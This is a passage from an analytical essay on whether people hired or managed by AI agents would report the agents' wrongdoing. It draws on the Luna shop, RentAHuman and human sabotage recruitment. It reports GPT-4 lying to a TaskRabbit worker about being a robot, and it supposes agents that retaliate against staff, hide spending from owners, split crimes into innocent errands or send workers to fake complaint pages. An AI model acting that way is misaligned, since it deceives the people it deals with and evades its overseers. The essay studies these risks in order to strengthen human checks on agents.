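Felix also ignores some of Luna's instructions. When Luna tells him to check something at the back, he sometimes stays on the shop floor so it isn't left unattended. The employee who later lost their job went further. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to a store, and Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was watching the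 shop.

This looks very different from the obedience of the Amsterdam students. It only loosely fits Lanz and colleagues' finding that people obey an AI supervisor less, because these instructions were trivial and ignoring them had few consequences for months. Someone who won't fetch a box for Luna might well refuse to help it commit fraud, but they wouldn't necessarily report it.

Staff at another Andon Labs business, a café in Stockholm, have been more vocal. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona, the agent in charge, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually displayed Mona's strangest orders to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

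The baristas were pointing out bad management rather than wrongdoing, and customers could do little about it, so this was not whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense. But they did correct an AI manager directly and then make its failures public, apparently without much fear. It probably helped that they worked together and could see that they all found the orders absurd; couriers who never meet could not build a shelf like this together.

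### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, though Luna played a smaller part in the dismissal than that suggests.

Luna had written an employee handbook before it hired anyone. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. An employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts would reach three late arrivals after about four shifts. But Andon Labs said the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one of the employee's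 solo shifts, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, according to The Next Web, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Ynetnews, and then dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation. According to Barmann, Luna informed the employee, but The Next Web and Pirate Wires both report that humans carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that it was best done in a conversation.

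Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" hints at the answer, so the case is weak evidence that Luna would have dismissed anyone on its own. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. These replays are also weak evidence if they included the same hint.

The employee lost the job for lateness, and nothing suggests that they had reported anything, so this was not retaliation. But the case gives some idea of how an AI manager might retaliate. Luna was slow, forgetful and lenient, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought that a human manager would have acted much earlier. An agent like that is not very frightening, but its leniency leaves it with unused reasons to dismiss people. If an employee with 11 overlooked late arrivals complained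 about the agent, it could cite all 11 in recommending dismissal, and the recommendation would look like ordinary discipline. Human reviewers would protect the employee only if they asked why the agent had raised the lateness just then.

An agent that can forget its own handbook can also forget an employee's warning about a safety hazard, so staff need someone else to tell.

### What the human company provides

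Andon Labs employs the staff Luna manages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that these employees have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. When it launched the shop, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added that this was true "for now."

This makes several steps towards a report easier. Employees know whom to tell, because a company with a name and an office oversees their manager. They have some reason to expect a report to work, since Petersson has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. They also risk less, because Luna cannot stop their pay or dismiss them on its own.

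Outside authorities can also find the employer. Sweden's labour protection authorities examined the Stockholm café and it passed, according to Lichtenberg. Inspectors can examine a business that has an address and somebody who must answer their letters.

Andon Labs is unusually receptive to reports of wrongdoing, though, because it runs these businesses to find out what goes wrong. An employee who caught Luna in a serious lie would give it useful material. An owner profiting from an agent's misconduct might be as unwelcoming as any other guilty employer. Barmann regards the shop mainly as a marketing tool for Andon Labs, which would give even this company a reason to prefer amusing failures to illegal ones.

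### If the owner did not know

If Luna started doing something harmful and hid it from Andon Labs, the shop's own staff would still have all of these advantages, including a legal employer, a wage and a person to call. A report would also be more useful than usual, because it would tell the owner something new, and an innocent owner would have good reason to act on it. This may be the situation in which humans are best able to act as a check on an AI agent.

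The position would be very different for people whom Luna hired without Andon Labs' knowledge, for example to run errands paid for with the company card. The shop's balance had fallen by $38,800 by August, according to Ynetnews. A $40 errand would be about 0.1% of that, so the owner could easily overlook it. For the person running the errand, little of the protection would survive:

- **A legal employer:** The owner might be responsible in law, but the worker would not know the owner's name.
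- **Guaranteed pay:** Nobody would have promised any, and an owner who learned of the scheme would probably cancel the card.
- **A human contact:** The worker would have only the agent's account, and an agent could pay somebody to pose as its manager.
- **Human review:** The agent could end the job or refuse to pay without asking anyone.

The logs might survive if the agent was still running on its owner's systems, but only someone who looked at them would benefit.

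A physical workplace makes this kind of secrecy harder. Somebody has to sign the lease and run the payroll, so an employee who becomes suspicious can usually trace the business to a person or a company.

In ordinary businesses, a more likely problem is owners who know about their agents but rarely check on them. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. An owner who used such a system might employ the staff properly and pay them on time, but never read the logs or answer messages. The staff would then have a legal employer but, in practice, nobody to report wrongdoing to. An inexpensive partial remedy would be to include a responsible human's name and phone number in every employment contract, though it would work only if that person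 answered calls.

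## RentAHuman: a marketplace where software hires people by the task

Someone who finds work through RentAHuman may have only a job description and an account name, whereas Luna's staff have guaranteed pay and a company they can call. The site was built for AI agents to hire people, so it should be the best place to see how the people they hire behave, but few people may have worked through it.

### How a job works

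Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on 1 February 2026. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains that developers can connect an AI agent to the site, where it can search for people by location and price. The agent then messages someone directly or posts a "bounty", a job that anyone can apply for. A posted job has four stages:

1. **Posting:** The client describes the task, the place, the pay and the proof it wants.
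2. **Application:** People apply, and the client chooses among them.
3. **Proof:** The worker does the job and sends evidence, typically a photo stamped with a time or location.
4. **Payment:** The site holds the money in escrow and releases it once the client approves the work.

According to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, clients can check whether a worker's profile is verified or let their AI agent choose the worker. Workers learn much less about the client. They are paid last, so questioning a job puts the fee at risk, and a worker who waits for the money before reporting will already have done the job.

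It is unclear how many people the site has found work for. In March, Becher reported more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 open jobs, and Tani said the site had fulfilled more than 5,500 jobs. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher had downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and that every profile showed zero bookings. Artificial Studio sells AI image and video tools and uses the story to advertise them, so its account needs some caution. Tani's figure and the zero bookings could both be true if the bookings figure covered only people whom clients hired directly, or if most of the jobs came after the download.

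Few people have had the chance to catch an AI agent doing something wrong on RentAHuman, so a lack of known reports is weak evidence about whether its workers would report wrongdoing.

### What the job posts ask for

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible posts on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places, because a single post can hire hundreds of people. Leaving out two joke offers of about $1 million, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. The two researchers classified the posts separately, discussed their disagreements and identified six types of abuse:

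| Type of abuse | Posts | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create new Gmail accounts for the client |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places available |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |
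| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as another person in job interviews |
| Getting around login security | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

Apart from the reconnaissance tasks, most of these posts are worded in a way that gives a worker some reason to be suspicious. But the researchers had to judge the posts by the same wording, so they would have missed any harmful plan whose tasks all looked innocent. They also defined abuse broadly. They counted the request to bring a man a cold Pepsi in Barcelona as security-relevant, though a worker would be very unlikely to report it to the police.

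Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules based on signs such as shared passwords, requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp, and low pay combined with many places. The rules flagged 52 posts (17.2%), and the researchers considered only one of them harmless. The true success rate is probably lower, because they tested the rules on posts they had already studied. The counts also don't quite match, since the six types contain about 35 posts but the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones. Still, a site could run such a filter cheaply and catch the crudest fraud.

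The filter would be less useful for the jobs that workers are most likely to misjudge. A request to create accounts with shared passwords should trigger the filter and make the worker suspicious, but a request for a library's opening hours does neither.

### Who is behind a post

Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels. Clients posted 52 with API keys, which let a program use the site, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

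A programmatic post does not necessarily come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short script that posts the same job 20 times, or use an AI agent but approve everything it posts. The share of automated posts could also be higher than 32.7%, because software can post jobs through the ordinary website by controlling a browser.

Mehta and Deshkumar found several signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Another client asked workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's computer, a mistake that a person checking the post would probably have noticed. But a simple script could produce either pattern without an AI choosing any goals. The researchers had direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users had not intended.

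Some supposed AI employers also have people managing them closely. Futurism, which reports that many of the site's jobs are publicity stunts, mentions the "human handlers" of an agent called Lobsty Klawfman.

Workers can't easily tell these cases apart. The site's data labelled the client as "human" in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 programmatic ones. The wrong label may not make people much less willing to report, since Purcell and colleagues' observers flagged dishonest instructions to humans and to AIs at similar rates. But it could make a report less useful. A worker who knew that software had posted a job might ask the site to warn the software's owner, who may not know what it is doing, while one who believed the label would assume that the person behind the post already knew.

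### Applications, refusals and reports

Mehta and Deshkumar give the total number of applications as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. Even the higher figure shows only that people were interested in paid work, not that they had agreed to do anything wrong. Some may have applied to dozens of jobs without reading the listings carefully. One of the researchers also applied for a job to see what would happen.

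Openly dubious posts still attracted plenty of applicants. A post asking for new email accounts received 87 applications, three times the median for the site. The one about passcodes received 79, and one from the client who wanted an impersonator received 72. The wording does not seem to have put people off, since about 10% of the email post's 841 views led to an application, compared with 5% or 9% across the site, depending on which total is right.

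Some of the other 754 views may have come from people who lived in the wrong country, opened the page twice or thought the pay was too low, so 754 is not a count of refusals. The study did not measure how many people declined or reported a job because it seemed wrong.

It does contain one clue about reports. Posts that openly asked for up to 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed on the site until they ended. Either nobody who saw them complained to the site, or the site left them up despite complaints. If complaints had no effect, workers would soon learn not to complain, just as many federal employees kept quiet because they thought nothing would be done.

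### Where a worker could complain

Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that the site had no apparent content moderation in February, and several abusive posts carried its "certified" badge. The company may have little capacity for moderation. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the start-up's investor, lists a team of three, and Becher reports that the founders were fixing bugs and payment errors by hand in March. In December 2026 the home page had instructions for posting a job, checking the proof and releasing the payment, but none for reporting a suspicious job, though individual job pages may have a reporting option.

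Taskrabbit, an older site for hiring people to do odd jobs, is a useful contrast. Its *Community Standards Policy* bans tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. Taskrabbit also asks people to report safety incidents so that it can investigate, and bans knowingly false reports. A written policy doesn't show that workers use it or that the company acts quickly, but workers can at least learn from it whom to contact.

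Mehta and Deshkumar want sites to label automated posts accurately, show warnings on risky types of job, and stop clients from withdrawing payment once people have applied. They propose the last change because of a job one of them applied for, which was to follow an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted his application or paid him. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded as hired, so this may be common.

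Unpaid workers might be more likely to complain, but probably about not being paid. Someone who has created 20 fraudulent accounts may also prefer not to draw attention to it. Some laws protect contractors from retaliation when they report wrongdoing, but a worker who was never formally hired may struggle to show that they were a contractor.

### A reporter who stopped answering

The most detailed first-hand account is by the journalist Reece Rogers, who tried to find work on the site and earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests. According to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Rogers applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, an AI company, and the client accepted him almost at once. He then learned that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up he had never heard of, and he ignored the next message.

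By the next day the agent had sent him ten more messages, sometimes only 30 minutes apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. It then began emailing his work address.

This is a good example of refusal without a report. Rogers learned the purpose of the job only after the client had accepted him. He disliked it and stopped replying. There was no crime to report, and although he did publish the story, publishing stories was his profession. Another worker in his position would probably have closed the page and told at most a friend.

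The agent's messages were more annoying than frightening. But if an agent had something to hide and had found a worker's other employer, it could threaten to tell that employer about an embarrassing or illegal job the worker had already done.

No worker seems to have publicly described reporting a RentAHuman job to the company or the police.

### The Taskrabbit worker who asked

In an older case, a worker became suspicious and questioned the agent. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could get a person to help it. The model contacted a worker on Taskrabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software.

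Cox, a reporter at *Vice*, quotes the exchange from OpenAI's description of the test. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, adding a laughing reaction. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide the truth and make up an excuse. It replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

The model had more help than the story suggests. Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that people could help the model when it got stuck over something that seemed fairly trivial. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the researchers also gave it details of a debit card with $250 on it. In an earlier exchange, a worker set up an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service for the model without asking whether it was a robot.

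The episode is old, and we can learn little from it about what current models can do. It is also only one case of how a person responded, and the worker had no particular reason to think the job was harmful. The worker did notice something odd, but could ask only the client, who told a quite believable lie. Asking a question like this protects a worker only if they can check the answer with someone else.

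### Splitting a crime into innocent errands

If an agent splits a crime into legal errands, as in Krook's terrorism example, none of the workers may know enough to object. Krook illustrates their legal position with a case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she did not know about the poison. For the same reason, a worker who knows nothing about a plan could be innocent of the crime but also unable to stop it.

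JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, gives a more practical example. A user tells an agent to find out everything it can about someone's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to confirm when the person leaves a certain building each morning, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house at night. Only the agent and its user see the results together. The commentary adds that an agent could create hundreds of these errands in the time a person takes to write one email.

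There are good reasons to doubt that hiring strangers for small parts of a plan would work for most crimes. Criminals have always been able to do this, and it has not become the usual way to commit a crime. Workers often notice warning signs, such as pay that is too high or a client who insists on secrecy. Deliberate ignorance, which lawyers call wilful blindness, is no defence. To keep its workers ignorant, an agent would also have to plan the deception, which gives anyone monitoring its reasoning a chance to catch it.

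The comparison with human criminals is the weakest of these points. Writing and supervising hundreds of small jobs is tedious for a person but cheap for software. The point about noticing is much stronger, but how strong depends on the task:

| Task | Would the worker notice something wrong? |
|---|---|
| Checking opening hours or photographing a building | Rarely, because the agent puts the answers together itself |
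| Renting a van or buying a backpack | Rarely, because people do this every day |
| Delivering a sealed parcel | Sometimes, depending on the address, the pay and any demand for secrecy |
| Teaching a stranger to shoot or to pick locks | Probably not from one lesson, but more likely if the same person teaches both |
| Opening accounts and handing over the passwords | Usually |
| Posing as someone else in a job interview | Almost always, because the worker has to tell the lies |

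Krook's argument applies best to information gathering and ordinary purchases. JURIST's surveillance example is particularly convincing because the workers have no further part in the plan once they have sent in their observations. The objection applies to tasks in which the worker has to deceive someone, handle something obviously illegal, or do several parts of the same plan.

Many serious crimes need both kinds of task. None of the workers in Krook's terrorism example builds a bomb or carries it into the stadium. The user, who wants the attack, might do that. An agent acting on its own would have to recruit someone who knows what the task is for, or deceive someone with a convincing story.

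So a plan may involve many more people than could report it. Suppose an agent hires ten people, and anyone who recognises the crime has a 30% chance of reporting it. If all ten recognised it and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 97%. If nine had innocent errands and only one saw enough to recognise the crime, the chance would be 30%.

The chance of a report could be even lower, because the agent can carefully choose the one person who gets the job that reveals the wrongdoing. It could offer that job only to someone who has already done a few slightly dishonest ones without complaint. Mehta and Deshkumar's impersonation post included a request for "discretion and confidentiality at all times", which probably discourages scrupulous applicants before they learn more.

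The rule against wilful blindness may not produce many reports either. What a worker suspected is hard to prove, and asking the agent an awkward question leaves a written record of the worker's doubts, so some will find it safer to finish the job without asking.

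## People recruited online for sabotage: who went to the police

Few people have worked for a misbehaving AI agent, but many have worked for a human employer who hid behind an account name. In Europe and Ukraine, recruiters whom officials link to Russian services use messaging apps to pay strangers for arson and surveillance, and the recruits may never meet the person in charge. *Неповнолітні смертники* (Урбанська, 2026), a Ukrainian news feature about teenage recruits, quotes a retired security service general who compares the method to how drug dealers find couriers on social media.

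The recruiters are human, so these cases can't show how people would feel about working for software. Most of the known cases also come from arrests. Recruits who did the job and got away left no record, and people who ignored the recruiter's message didn't either.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that companies used to send goods and aid to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage but hurt nobody. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) trace the order to the Wagner Group, a Russian military company that the UK had banned as a terrorist organisation six months earlier. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*, two of the men were the first people prosecuted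 under the National Security Act 2023.

The job went through several hands. Only Dylan Earl dealt with Wagner's recruiters, and the others worked for him or for somebody he had hired:

| Person | How he got involved | When he learned that Wagner was behind it | Total sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Contacted Wagner on Telegram, a messaging app | Before the fire | 23 years |
| Jake Reeves | Earl offered him the job | After the fire | 13 years |
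| Nii Mensah | Reeves, a friend from college, recruited him | After the fire | 10 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Mensah recruited him | After the fire | 9 years and 10 months |
| Ugnius Asmena | Mensah recruited him | After the fire | 8 years |
| Ashton Evans | Bought cocaine from Earl | In March 2024, probably before the fire | 10 years |

Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena all knew the job was arson. If each had independently had a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). But Reeves and Mensah chose people they expected to say yes. Also, if one of the four had called the police that evening, there might have been no fire. They had very little time to report it, since Earl seems to have offered Reeves the job on the day of the fire.

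They had another three weeks afterwards to go to the police before Earl was arrested. He was planning attacks on a Russian dissident's London businesses and wanted to have him kidnapped. Reeves now knew who the client was and boasted about it to a friend. He also recruited Mensah again, and Mensah was willing to consider the work. The judge does not mention anyone in the group going to the police.

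Earl didn't pay Mensah and Reeves what they expected, but they stayed in contact with him and spent weeks chasing the money. Mensah said he had been expecting £20,000 and Reeves £8,000. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl was due £9,000 but received less because he had gone ahead without his handler's approval. The judge accepted that Reeves may have discussed the second plan partly to trick Earl into paying. So workers might not go to the police when an AI agent withholds their fee, because the hope of getting the money gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

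### Prosecuted for not telling the police

Evans, who was 19 and lived in south Wales, took no part in the fire. Seven years of his sentence were for failing to disclose information about terrorist acts, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. People in the UK have no general duty to report crimes, but terrorism is an exception.

Earl had sent Evans part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. Ten days after the fire, Earl tried to recruit him for an attack on the dissident's wine shop. Evans said he could arrange it for £25,000 and asked whether it could be done without hurting anyone. When Evans read about Earl's arrest, he got rid of his phone. The police arrested him six weeks after they arrested Earl. He told them that he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad cocaine, but at the trial he admitted realising after Earl's arrest that what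 he knew might help the police.

Evans had good reasons to keep quiet. The evidence against Earl was mixed up with evidence of Evans's own drug dealing, and Evans was on licence from an earlier sentence. He might have gone to prison if he had come forward, whereas the accomplices in laboratory games risked no punishment for what they had already done. He may not have known that he had a legal duty to report, and if he did know, it did not outweigh this risk.

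The duty is also hard to enforce. Counter Terrorism Policing reports that the jury convicted Evans of one count but cleared him of the other, which concerned the Leyton fire. The jury also cleared a friend of Reeves of two similar counts. English juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors doubted what the two men knew or doubted that this knowledge would have helped the police.

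The judge ruled that the men who set the fire had committed a crime with a terrorist connection, which made it more serious, even though they had not known about Wagner. She compared them to a burglar paid to steal a locked case. If the case turns out to contain vital medicine for a gravely ill person, the crime is worse than the burglar realised, but he took that risk when he agreed to steal it. The terrorist connection added less to the men's sentences than it would have if they had known about it. Someone who knowingly commits a crime for an anonymous AI agent might be taking the same kind of risk.

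### Ukraine's reporting chatbot

Ukraine has tried to get people to report recruiters as soon as they are approached. In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (the SSU, or SBU in Ukrainian) launched a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" (the FSB is Russia's security service). The SSU says in *Burn the FSB-man* that it put the chatbot on Telegram because recruiters use that app most. In a few clicks, people can tell the SSU where the recruiter contacted them, what the recruiter wanted them to attack, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname.

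The SSU counted more than 1,300 reports in the first weeks. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) gives a total of over 5,000 for April 2025. By February 2026 the total was over 18,000, according to Olena Semykina, an adviser to the SSU's acting head, in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). That is about 40 reports a day.

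In November 2026, a deputy head of the National Police said that 285 children had come to the police with their parents to report recruitment attempts (Укрінформ, *До поліції вже звернулися майже 300 дітей із заявами про спроби вербування*).

It is much less clear how many arrests the reports have led to. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping the authorities detain more than 600 people in 18 months, but the chatbot had existed for only about four of those months. The SSU says that it and the police detained more than 450 people for arson in 2024, but the chatbot was running for only the last two weeks of that year. There is no official figure for how many of these arrests began with a report. The SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* says that the authorities prevented 84 attacks in 2026, but doesn't separate those that somebody reported from those that investigators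 discovered themselves.

The SSU has described a few individual successes. A student in the Ternopil region went to a police officer a few days after a talk at her school or university, and her report prevented a crime and identified the recruiter. The SSU's *Through information campaign ‘Burn the FSB-man’* describes a 15-year-old girl in Ivano-Frankivsk who used the chatbot to report a man who had offered her money to take a bomb to a busy park. Officers followed the plot from then on. When she refused to deliver the bomb, the recruiter threatened to expose her to the SSU, which already knew about the plot from her report. This kind of blackmail works only on someone who hasn't reported yet, which is a good reason to report early.

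These stories come from a wartime security service that wants more people to use its chatbot, so they probably show its best results and overstate how often people report. The Leyton case is misleading in the opposite way, because a completed attack is likely to be one that nobody reported in time.

### Why 18,000 reports are not a reporting rate

To calculate a reporting rate, the SSU would need to know how many people realised that someone was trying to recruit them. Assuming each of the 18,000 reports came from a different person, the rate would be 50% if 36,000 people realised this, but 1% if 1.8 million did.

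It is also hard to say who counts as having been approached by a recruiter. A Telegram channel linked to Wagner had over 500,000 subscribers and published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to contact a recruiter. Some subscribers may have seen all of them and others none. One person might also report several accounts, or ten people might report the same one.

Comparing reports with known recruits does not show what share of the children approached by recruiters went to the police, because a child who deleted the message appears in neither count. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) gives the SSU's count of minors recruited in 2024–2026 as 365. The 285 children who went to the police are 44% of the combined 650, but they may be a different share of all the children approached.

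As in the earlier example of an agent that approaches people one at a time, silent refusals don't affect the chance that somebody reports a recruiter before anybody accepts. The 365 minors were 26.4% of all the recruits the SSU knew about, which implies about 1,380 recruits in total. Using these figures, the chance that a report comes first is:

18,000 / (18,000 + 1,380) ≈ 93%

This is far above the 10% for the Amsterdam students, but it is probably much too high. If there were ten times as many recruits as the SSU knows about, the chance would be about 57%, and duplicate reports would lower it further. The two figures also cover different periods.

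Even a correct report may expose only an account, which a recruiter in Russia can easily replace.

### What makes people more likely to report

The chatbot is easy to use, and the SSU has also publicized it on billboards, on television and through influencers. Officers have visited schools and universities, where they give students personal phone numbers to call at any time. Semykina says it is an illusion to think children will learn about the danger from the news. Having somewhere to report is not enough by itself, since nobody in the Leyton group seems to have used the UK's website for reporting suspected terrorism.

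Ukrainians also have strong reasons to want to stop the recruiters. Many would see that burning an army vehicle helps a country that is attacking them, and a request to carry a bomb is obviously criminal. In Leyton, Reeves thought the target was a "bad person", and three of the others did not know the purpose of the fire either. But hearing about Wagner did not make Reeves or Mensah go to the police, so knowing who is behind a request may lead people to report it mainly when they find out before they have done anything wrong.

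The campaign also appeals to self-interest. Semykina describes how a handler detonated a bomb while two teenagers were carrying it, killing one and badly injuring the other. The SSU tells children that they could be killed or maimed for a job that pays 200 hryvnias, about $5. People who believe this have a reason to report even if they care little about the intended victims.

The SSU also asks people to report offers that look harmless, such as delivering an unknown parcel, photographing a building or buying certain things from a hardware shop. This could help when a recruiter splits a plan into errands that seem innocent, because people can report an errand without working out the plan. A site where AI agents hire people could give similar advice, although photographing a building is also an ordinary job there.

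### What keeps people quiet

Recruits usually accept for money. InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових* (2026) cites an analysis finding that about 80% of recruited minors carried out tasks for pay. In the Leyton group, Asmena was effectively homeless, Mensah was off work with an injured leg and Reeves wanted money for ketamine.

Many recruits are also very young. More than a quarter of those known to the SSU were minors, and the six men sentenced in the Leyton case were between 19 and 22 at the time. Recruiters may tell teenagers that they are too young to be punished, although Ukraine can prosecute people for some serious crimes from the age of 14. Younger people may be easier to persuade, or recruiters may seek them out, so their share of recruits doesn't show that they are less likely than adults to report.

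The first task is often small. Урбанська describes games in which a child has to follow a route and photograph bridges or electricity substations to reach the next level. In others, the child puts up leaflets or leaves a package for a small payment, and then the tasks get harder and the prizes bigger. By the time a task is clearly criminal, the child may already have done something they are afraid to admit.

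Recruiters also use that fear, sometimes by inventing an offence. The SSU warns that some pose as Ukrainian officials, threaten people with prosecution for supposedly buying medicine from Russian websites, and then demand help with an attack. Immunity for minor earlier tasks might make such threats less effective, although it would be harder to justify for someone who had already set a fire.

Some recruits think they are helping their own country. Semykina says that callers convince elderly people that the SSU is calling and needs their help to catch a traitor. When officers detained one retired soldier, he could not believe that he had not been working for his own country. Someone in his position would see no reason to report the job to the SSU, because he would think the SSU had given it to him. An AI agent could exploit the same kind of trust by claiming to work for the police or the hiring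 site's safety team.

Even people who decide to report may contact the wrong account. The SSU says the enemy has created fake copies of its chatbot, and it tells people to use only links from official pages and check the address's spelling. An AI agent could similarly give its workers a link to a fake complaints page, so a hiring site should show workers the real page before they speak to any client.
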